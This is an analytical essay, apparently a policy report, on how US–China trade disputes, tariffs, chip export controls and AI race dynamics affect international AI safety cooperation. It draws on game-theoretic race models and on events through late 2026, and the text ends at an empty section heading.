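# Do Trade Wars and the AI Race Undermine International Work on AI Safety?

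## The international bodies, the trade disputes and how to judge harm

International work on AI safety is the joint effort of governments to understand and limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of it dates from 2023 or later. It takes place through a series of summits, the G7 group of rich democracies, the United Nations, a network of government testing institutes and the organisations that write technical standards. These governments also compete with each other. The United States and China both want to lead in AI. The United States restricts the chips that Chinese firms may buy, and since 2025 it has raised tariffs on rivals and on allies, including the European Union.

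Some observers think rivalry has already severely damaged international work on AI safety. The London think tank Chatham House calls cooperation on AI "near impossible" under present conditions. But it blames weak institutions and the power of private companies as well as geopolitics, so judging the harm done by the trade disputes requires a way to separate their effects from those of other causes.

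### Safety, ethics and two kinds of rivalry

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AI ethics covers fairness, rights and accountability, including questions such as whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than men, whether the police may run facial recognition on a crowd, and who answers for a wrong decision. The two fields overlap. A diagnostic system that misses disease in one ethnic group is both unfair and dangerous, and people in both fields want outsiders to be able to inspect models. But a model could be fair and still unsafe, for example by treating every user alike while explaining to all of them how to culture a pathogen.

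The distinction matters politically because rivalry need not affect both fields equally, and a single verdict on "AI governance" would hide the difference. The legal scholar Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, observed that the second Trump administration had attacked international coordination on bias, privacy and misinformation. The administration left some room for coordination on cybersecurity and on alignment, the work of making systems do what their makers intend, because failures there could threaten national security. Governments that disagree about rights may still share an interest in avoiding catastrophe. Werbach's precedent is the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow both wanted to prevent an accidental nuclear launch.

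Work is multilateral when three or more states take part under shared rules or in a shared body, and talks between two states are bilateral. A trade war is a cycle in which states raise tariffs or other barriers against each other to force concessions. An AI race is a competition between states or firms to build more capable AI first. Trade wars and AI races often overlap, but a tariff on furniture has little to do with AI, and states could compete hard over AI without any tariffs.

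### The bodies and their powers

| Body | Began | Members | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | November 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain | Governments, companies and researchers whom each host invites | Issue declarations that states may sign; no legal force |
| G7, through its Hiroshima AI Process | May 2023 (the G7 itself dates from the 1970s) | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part | Agree principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies |
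| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | August 2025 | 40 experts | Assess the evidence; no power over states |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | August 2025 | All UN member states, with companies and civil society | Host discussion; no power over states |
| Network of testing institutes | 2024 | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Share research and testing methods; no power over states |
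| Joint AI committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC | 2017 | National standards bodies, including those of the US and China | Publish voluntary standards, which gain force when a law or contract refers to them |

Almost all of these bodies lack the power to bind a state, so they depend on persuasion, expertise and governments' wish to look cooperative. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which is not in the table, is a treaty and binds the countries that ratify it.

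The UN bodies have the widest reach. States agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, according to the CADE Project's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. The resolution that settled the details, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), passed without a vote in August 2025. That broad support came with a narrower scope. The July 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), confined both bodies to non-military AI, which excludes the uses over which rival armed forces compete. Chatham House adds that the UN's practice of working by consensus can weaken agreements to what the least willing member will accept.

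AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, are closer to the technology. US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched a network of them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The network does not include China, and its members' mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), lists shared research and testing among their four priorities.

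### Tariffs, export controls and pressure on other countries' rules

A tariff is a tax on imports, paid by the importer. The foreign goods stay on sale, usually at a higher price. The US law that matters most at the end of 2026 is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign trade practices and respond to them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) describes the procedure. USTR opens a case, on its own initiative or in response to a petition, and asks the foreign government for consultations. It takes public comments and then decides whether the government's practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens US commerce. If so, USTR may impose tariffs, withdraw trade concessions or accept a settlement. The action lapses after four years unless someone asks to continue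 it and USTR reviews the case.

The first Trump administration used Section 301 in 2018 to put tariffs of 7.5% to 25% on about $370 billion of Chinese imports, in four rounds. China retaliated with tariffs on $100 billion of American goods. Importers sued over the tariffs that USTR added in response, but a federal appeals court held in September 2025 that the statute allows such additions. Section 301 also sets no maximum rate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Section 301 Tariffs to Address Forced Labor* (2026) points out, so US law leaves plenty of room for escalation.

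An export control forbids the sale of certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. If a supplier cannot get a licence, the buyer goes without, whatever they would pay. The official reason for the controls is national security. American controls also cover foreign-made items that contain more than a minimal share of US content.

In January 2026 the Trump administration combined export controls with tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examined the arrangement. Until then, officials would by default refuse licences to sell China the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip. Now they decide case by case, and the chips must first pass through the United States for testing, incurring a 25% tariff on the way in. Critics can argue that the tariff is a disguised licence fee, which the export-control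 statute forbids, or a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids. Defenders can reply that it falls on imports and would spare chips made in America. Either way, the government now charges for sales that it restricts on security grounds, which arguably makes it harder for Washington to present its chip controls as a matter of security alone.

The third instrument is pressure against another country's regulation. One government calls a foreign rule a non-tariff barrier (a rule other than a customs duty that makes it harder to import or sell foreign goods or services) and threatens penalties unless the other government changes it. Section 301 suits this purpose because its definition of commerce includes services and investment. In 2019 and 2020 USTR investigated taxes on digital services in 11 jurisdictions, then suspended its tariffs to allow time for negotiation. But when USTR opened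 a case against Brazil in July 2025 over digital trade, electronic payments and other matters, a 25% tariff with some exemptions followed a year later. The EU's digital rules, including its AI law, have drawn similar threats.

These instruments would harm a safety body in different ways. An ordinary tariff could do so only indirectly, by souring relations or by giving one side a reason to withhold cooperation until it gets something in return. Export controls affect the AI race directly, since they restrict who can buy the computing power to train frontier models. Regulatory pressure is also direct, because it targets the rules themselves.

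### The trade disputes in December 2026

The current round of US tariffs began after the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency-powers law behind President Trump's 2025 global tariffs does not authorise tariffs. The administration imposed a temporary 10% tariff under another statute and turned to Section 301 for longer-lasting ones. In July, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet*, it imposed tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on 60 trading partners, which supply 99.4% of US imports, on the ground that they fail to keep out goods made with forced labour.

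On 25 November, USTR (2026) announced findings against a narrower group of 14 economies, all of them already among the 60. The complaint this time is "structural excess capacity", USTR's term for underused factory capacity that government policy sustains. The 14 include China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India.

Most Chinese goods would face tariffs of up to 20%, or up to 40% if China fails to honour its truce with Washington, according to Ventura's *Trump Administration Unveils New Tariffs for China, the European Union, and More* (2026). Stan's *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (2026) reports that about $30 billion of Chinese goods would be exempt. Vietnam's draft ceiling of 35% is higher than China's 20%, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026), although early reports ranked China's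 rate highest. But China's new duty would be added to 25% tariffs left from Trump's first term, bringing the total on some Chinese goods to 45%.

The proposed rate for the EU is 15%, and it could rise to 20% if Brussels does not keep to its existing trade deal. USTR subtracts the ordinary customs duty when it sets the EU figure, so the 15% is closer to a total rate than to a surcharge.

None of these tariffs was in force in early December. Requests to speak at the hearings and written comments are due by 5 January 2027. According to ABC News' *Trump admin proposes new tariffs on China, EU* (2026), Jamieson Greer, who heads USTR, said he expected nothing to take effect for a couple of months and also wanted talks among several countries about excess capacity. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, thinks the tariffs will hurt efforts to solve the problem of excess capacity.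 People disagree in much the same way about AI, over whether pressure would bring a reluctant government into talks or convince it that the talks are a trap.

The truce between the United States and China runs out on 10 January, five days after the comment deadline. The two sides reached it in autumn 2025 and agreed a two-month extension around a summit in Washington in September 2026. According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), Beijing's side of the deal is to keep a 10% additional tariff on American goods and leave another 24% suspended. It is also waiving export controls on certain critical minerals and holding off on measures against American firms it has blacklisted. Beijing has reserved the right to adjust its countermeasures depending on what Washington does next, and said it was watching the plan for new Section 301 tariffs.

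USTR's complaint is about factories, not AI models. But the September summit that extended the truce also produced plans for US–China communication on AI, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). If the truce lapses in January, what happens to those plans will be fairly direct evidence of whether a dispute over goods affects communication on AI.

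### How to judge harm and its cause

An international body can weaken in one respect and hold up in others, so it helps to judge harm on four separate measures. The first is who takes part, with most weight on the states where companies build frontier AI. The second is the mandate, or what members allow the body to do, which can shrink even if the membership stays the same. The network of testing institutes began with "AI safety" in its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), with the same ten members. The new name alone is weak evidence that the mandate has shrunk, but it is a reason to check the work programme.

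The next measure is output, such as joint tests, scientific reports and published standards. A well-attended body that meets on schedule but produces nothing useful fails on this measure. The last measure is whether any rules bind the states. Almost no binding rules existed to begin with, so there was little for trade conflict to undo. Any damage would mainly be the absence of rules that governments might otherwise have agreed, which is much harder to prove than a walkout.

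It is easier to show that something got worse than to show that trade conflict caused it. To blame trade conflict, one should first check that the change came after the tariff, control or threat. This is difficult because American tariffs on Chinese goods have been in place since 2018, before every AI initiative in the table except the standards committee began. It is more useful to compare periods of milder and more severe trade conflict, especially before and after the global tariffs of 2025.

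Unfortunately, that line nearly coincides with Trump's return to office in January 2025, which brought a different view of AI as well as of trade. In Werbach's account, the Biden administration treated AI as a race that America could lead without necessarily winning, and worked on shared risks in the meantime. The Trump administration thinks the race has a winner, and dismisses global governance. An American retreat from a safety body in 2025 could therefore come from the new administration's beliefs about AI rather than from the tariffs, which resulted from the same election. Comparing countries under trade pressure with countries free of it helps only a little, because since July 2026 almost every significant trading partner of the United States has faced the new tariffs.

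The next thing to look for is the reason a government gives. If a minister postpones a rule and cites a tariff threat, that is good but not conclusive evidence that the threat caused the delay. Governments sometimes blame foreigners for a decision they wanted anyway, and they seldom like to admit that they gave way. Private lobbying records, drafts and the order in which officials made their decisions can be better evidence than a speech.

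Other causes could weaken work on AI safety even without a trade conflict. Chatham House attributes the EU's shift away from safety to industry pressure, fear of a US backlash and worry about growth, and only the fear of a backlash has to do with trade. The digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels reportedly grew by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million. Doubt about the risk also matters, since a government that thinks catastrophic harm is unlikely will not spend much to prevent it. Another cause is lack of money. Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House reckons is less than the big private labs spend in a week. An institute on that budget would struggle to keep up with the labs even if there were no tariffs.

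The case for blaming trade conflict is strongest when a specific threat came before a policy change, the officials who made the change cited the threat, and no domestic group was already winning the same change. If a retreat began before the threat, trade conflict may have sped it up but did not start it.

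## Why competing states hesitate to accept safety limits

A government that takes the danger of AI seriously and faces no tariff threats can still have reason to refuse safety limits. Limits slow development, and a rival that does not accept them may get ahead. Researchers have modelled this problem since at least 2013. Their models help identify which features of a trade dispute could change a government's decision about AI and which should make no difference.

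### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

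A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and none knows its own capability or any other team's. If one team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s times the enmity, e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. When every team chooses this level, none can do better by changing its own choice alone, so the teams are in a Nash equilibrium.

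If μ is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If the original two teams halve their enmity, both choose total safety and the risk disappears. A trade war could plausibly raise enmity, but enmity here means only how much a state would mind the other side winning the AI race, which even a bitter dispute over steel might not change.

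Adding more teams usually makes a race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

More surprisingly, giving teams more information can raise the risk. With two teams, μ of 1 and an enmity of 1, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is equally high if they learn everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind.

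In the older model, which might seem to count against letting rivals inspect each other's work, the teams choose only once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously and reaches the opposite conclusion about secrecy. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a mutual slowdown more tempting. Real governments and companies do watch and respond to each other, so I would give this result more weight than the older one on inspections.

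### A worked example

The role of trust is easier to see in an example with two states. Each state can restrain itself by accepting safety limits, or it can race. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3 | 1 |
| **State races** | 4 | 2 |

Each state gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival shows restraint, racing yields 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, it yields 2 instead of 1. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint. Trust does not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would do better by racing.

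The payoff from racing alone might fall from 4 to 2.5 if, for example, the government comes to think that a rushed system could escape its control. Restraint is then the better choice if the rival also shows restraint (3 against 2.5), but racing is still better if the rival races (2 against 1). If p is the probability that the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Restraint is therefore worth more only if p is above 2/3.

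| Situation, when racing alone pays 2.5 | Probability that the rival restrains | Value of restraint | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a dispute | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.375 |
| A dispute lowers trust | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| A tariff costs the state 0.5 whatever it does, and trust holds | 0.75 | 2.0 | 1.875 |
| Trust is low, but racing carries a penalty of 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

A dispute that lowers trust from 0.75 to 0.6 ends restraint, even if it has nothing to do with AI and nobody has changed their mind about the danger. But a tariff that applies whatever the state does about AI reduces the value of restraint and racing by the same amount. It makes the state poorer but doesn't change its choice unless it also damages trust.

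A penalty that falls only on racing has a different effect. At 0.4, it lowers the required trust from 2/3 to 0.4, so restraint is worthwhile again even though trust is still at 0.6. Proposals for market-access clubs, which would admit only countries or products that meet safety rules, rely on this effect. But if the payoff for racing alone is 4, a penalty of 0.4 is too small to make restraint worthwhile; it would have to exceed 1.

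*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model that can produce either of the two games the United States and China might be playing. In the model, two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each can proceed at a baseline pace or accelerate by taking fewer precautions. If either accelerates, the resulting system is more dangerous for both.

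Suppose that coming first is worth 8 units more than coming second, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. The expected gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If the expected harm from the added danger is below 1.6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 1.6, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual acceleration is stable too. This is because once a rival accelerates, both countries face the danger anyway, and holding back only lowers a country's own chance of coming first.

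Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also consider the case where one state is ahead. They find that states are most inclined to race when they are nearly level, because cutting a few corners could then decide the winner. They also think a mutual pause is becoming more plausible as people grow more worried about losing control of AI, citing open letters and opinion polls. This is fairly weak evidence about states, since a government may refuse to give up a lead even if its public is worried about AI.

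Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's conduct. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a player who chose "Unsafe" moved 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more, but ran a higher risk of a setback at the end. The data did not support either of the researchers' predictions, which were that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would matter.

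In an exploratory analysis, the opponent's behavior did seem to matter, as players were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had done so. The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain because the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could affect everyone.

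### Mutually assured deregulation

Governments' beliefs about the race depend partly on what politicians and companies tell them. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues that talk of a race has weakened oversight on all sides. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a country giving up safety rules now in order to win, while planning to deal with the risks afterwards. When rivals all do this, each is exposed to the others' unsafe systems as well as its own.

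The United States offers several examples of this reluctance to accept safety limits. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI executive order, saying its requirements threatened American leadership. A few months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the ban's supporters warned of losing the race to China. OpenAI told the government that state rules could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership instead. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models.

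China's draft rules for generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before launching a service. The final version of July 2023 dropped the blanket licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abroad, Chinese officials endorse responsible development but resist any framework that might contain China's progress. Abiri thinks the same wariness explains why international pledges have been so weak, since each power fears binding limits would restrain it more than its rival.

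This evidence shows convincingly that people use the race as an argument against regulation, but less convincingly that the argument changes policy. Companies had commercial reasons to oppose state laws whatever China was doing, and the ten-year ban never became law. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence on China is circumstantial, because the government does not publish its deliberations. Beijing may have softened its draft simply because it wanted the industry to grow.

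Forgoing safety rules to gain a lead in AI makes sense for a government only if the lead lasts long enough to be worth having, the rules would slow development significantly, and coming first makes the country safer.

### How much is there to win, and how much do rules cost?

The race model assumes one decisive prize. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that most scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons reject the idea that competition over AI as a whole is an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. A country could build the best model and still gain less from it than a rival that puts slightly worse models into more factories and hospitals. Abraham and colleagues note signs that the United States cares more about building frontier models and China more about spreading their use. They also acknowledge that their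 results would change if there were an advantage in coming second and learning from the leader.

Leads in AI have also shrunk quickly. Abiri cites a ranking based on users' preferences between chatbots, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On one widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. These figures are old, and they may exaggerate how far China had caught up, because a test can't show much difference between models that both score near full marks.

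Even a short lead could matter if AI becomes good enough to speed up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then grow instead of shrinking. Nobody can rule this out from the 2024 record, and it is the main reason it remains plausible that the race will have one decisive winner.

In any case, governments will act on what they believe they would gain by winning the race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought the first to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual processes. In the worked example, these participants would put the payoff from racing alone nearer 4 than 2.5.

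Safety rules sometimes slow companies down. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they completed a security assessment. Abiri fairly uses the case to show that Chinese AI is substantially regulated, but it also undermines his suggestion that rules need not cause long delays. If a lead lasts only months, a six-month delay could erase it, though the country might also regain it quickly.

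The delays seem to depend heavily on how the rules are designed. Most leading Chinese models got through the filing process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. Similarly, the median review time for a new American drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress funded the regulator better and set it deadlines. Bad rules can be very expensive, and Abiri's own example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

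Some of his other evidence is weaker. He points out that British financial firms that completed a supervised trial with their regulator later attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But promising firms may have been more likely to apply and to finish, so the trial itself may explain little of the difference. Evidence from banking and medicine also cannot show how long it would take to test a frontier model for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. Well-designed rules probably do slow development, but much less than their opponents claim.

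### Rival firms and rival states

Much of the pressure to hurry comes from competition between companies. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a few companies and the other between two superpowers. Most models of the international race leave companies out. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their firms' choices, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as a contest between two equal players, while acknowledging that private firms and smaller states may also be involved.

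By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Companies increasingly accepted that a slowdown might be necessary, but none thought it could slow down alone without falling behind. In September, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of other American AI companies soon supported him.

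Firms can have a reason to take risks even without a foreign rival. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that companies will deploy AI systems they have not properly checked, because the companies keep the profit while society bears much of the risk. Fudenberg and Koh are somewhat more hopeful. In their model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, so self-interest can be enough to make them slow down. Both firms race when the risk is low, but racing is no longer stable when the risk is high enough. At intermediate levels of risk, they could either race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do.

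A government can restrain competition between its own companies with one law that applies to all of them, without any foreign government's permission. Critics of a managed slowdown warn that such laws could protect the profits of the leading firms. But the objection that tends to matter most in Washington is that American firms would be restricted while Chinese firms carried on. So even if most of the day-to-day competitive pressure on companies comes from other companies, rivalry between states still makes governments reluctant to relieve it.

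### The case for staying ahead

Some people who take the risks seriously think slowing down would make the world less safe. If a careful country holds back, a careless one may build the most powerful systems first, and everyone will have to live with its mistakes. A country that leads can also influence the rules others adopt. Anthropic made this case in May 2026, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The same reasoning supports American chip controls.

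The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the company has also said slowing the technology would likely be good if it were possible. These positions are compatible because a developer with a comfortable lead has time for testing that one with a close rival may feel it lacks. According to Semafor, Amodei made a similar argument in a January 2026 essay, urging democracies to outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

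The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this view some support. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one that is 0.8 ahead chooses 0.8. Roussel and colleagues likewise describe a situation in which the leader would rather pause, but a laggard keeps racing because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake.

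Another argument is that safety researchers need access to the most advanced systems because they cannot study failures that have not yet appeared. On this view, a country that falls behind might lose its ability to do the most useful safety work. Abiri replies that rules requiring tests and gradual release would still let researchers study advanced models, and might make their work more systematic. That seems right about most rules, though it would not apply to a complete halt to development.

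His more serious reply is that the leading country would find it hard to keep its technology to itself. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, leaked in March 2023, and others soon built on them. A country that took safety seriously could therefore win the race and still see careless users running copies of its systems. Hatz describes a related worry from the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project. Ord concluded that rival AI teams would stay close behind even with wartime secrecy, so the leader would have little time to work on safety at the end.

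A lead also makes the world safer only if the leader eventually uses it to take precautions. Stopping to test a model shrinks the lead, so a government that fears its rival can always find a reason to postpone testing. Safety work can also encourage haste. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, summarised by Hatz, investment in safety sometimes increases the total risk because it makes countries more willing to deploy immature systems.

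The case for staying ahead is a good argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against limits that bind both sides, since neither would fall behind if both complied. Each side would still need to know whether the other was complying. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs verification, meaning ways to check that parties are keeping an agreement, and that threats to punish cheating are useless if nobody can detect it. Without verification, each government must estimate the other's intentions for itself. Chinese leaders have their own reasons to think that an American victory would be dangerous, and both countries will race if both governments decide that leading is safest.

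## Export controls and the US–China safety talks

China's unease about an American lead in AI comes partly from US export controls on computer chips. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips away from Chinese firms, and some Chinese state-linked media suspect that AI safety talks would serve the same purpose. The two governments nevertheless resumed official talks on AI in 2026, during their trade conflict.

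### How the chip controls work

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring licences to export the most advanced chips to China. A year later it extended the rules to more chips and countries to close loopholes. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained at the time that BIS wanted to limit China's ability to make high-end chips as well as buy them.

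Exporters apply for a licence to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews applications under a published policy. That policy can matter more than the list of controlled chips. Nvidia's H200 still needs a licence, but BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made one easier to get. One condition is that the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that sales on these terms would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

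According to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence to buy controlled chips since November 2023, even if it takes delivery in another country, and BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026. But a Chinese AI company could instead rent computing time from a data centre that somebody else owned in Malaysia or Thailand.

BIS acted against these rentals on 16 November 2026. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a rule that restricts chip exports to overseas data centres serving Chinese AI firms, with an exemption for systems that online retailers and social media companies use. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for licences for advanced chips, because Washington sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will end up in China. The Treasury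 and the National Security Council wrote the rule after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over how to regulate foreign sales.

The same rule formally abolished a worldwide licensing system the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system and would replace it "in the future". The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. The number of chips China gets has therefore depended at least as much on enforcement and arguments inside Washington as on the wording of the rules.

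### When the controls reached AI models

The Biden system of January 2025 would have covered models as well as chips. According to the legal news site JD Supra, it set worldwide controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights. The Trump administration dropped that plan, but in June 2026 it used export controls against models more drastically.

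On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order, also issued in June, asked companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order called this arrangement voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* likewise describes the review as only nominally voluntary.

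A government can cut off access to a model much faster than access to computing power. Customers who use a model over the internet can lose it the same day, while chips already in a foreign data centre keep working after the US government changes its policy. Anthropic already restricted access in China, so the withdrawal probably had little effect on Chinese users. Most people who lost access must have been elsewhere, including in allied countries whose governments had no say in the decision.

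It is hard to measure how much this damaged allies' confidence. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and allies could see it as a mistake by an administration still learning to use its powers. But both the interruption and the November chip rule gave them good reason to doubt that friendship with Washington guarantees access. Thailand is a US treaty ally and Singapore belongs to the same network of testing institutes as the United States, yet companies in both countries now need licences.

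That doubt could affect safety in two ways. An interruption in access could stop joint testing just when a powerful new system appears, because a foreign institute cannot test a model it cannot use. Governments that fear losing access also have more reason to pay for frontier models of their own. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors usually make a disaster more likely.

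### Do the controls buy time?

The main argument for chip controls is that they protect the American lead, and so preserve time for safety work. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Amodei, in a September 2026 essay, called for slower AI development and also urged the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its chip restrictions.

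China's recent progress makes this less convincing. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in 2026, people in Silicon Valley were shocked at how close it came to the best American models. But Chinese firms had been renting restricted chips abroad, and American officials also accuse them of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Kimi K3 is therefore good evidence that leaky controls do not hold China back by much, but weaker evidence about what strict controls would do.

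Critics also argue that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from a domestic supplier, which gains revenue and experience that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. Once Chinese chips are good enough, Washington can no longer slow China by refusing licences. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment have the opposite effect, since they make it harder for Chinese suppliers to meet the demand that the chip restrictions create.

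The H200 decision was a partial test of this argument. If American restrictions were the main reason Chinese firms chose domestic chips, loosening them should have brought many of those firms back. Ten months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that the Chinese were "probably many years behind", but his role in defending US policy likely inclined him toward that view.

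The weak demand has several possible explanations. Beijing may have wanted its own chip industry whatever Washington did, in which case the controls added little to its efforts. Or the restrictions since 2022 may have persuaded Chinese buyers that American supply is unreliable, and a licence that Washington can withdraw did not change their minds. The 25% tariff on the chips may also have deterred some buyers by itself. In any of these cases, selling China more second-tier chips would probably not make it dependent on American suppliers again soon.

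Export controls might also help enforce a future safety agreement. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that a government tracking them could much more easily check who was building which models. Chip smuggling shows that the American system is far from able to do this, and the system would cover a smaller share of the relevant chips each year as Chinese production grew.

The controls have probably gained some time, but less than they would have if Washington had enforced them consistently. The Trump administration seems unlikely to use that time to be more cautious, since it has rejected calls to slow down.

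### A security rule in a trade deal

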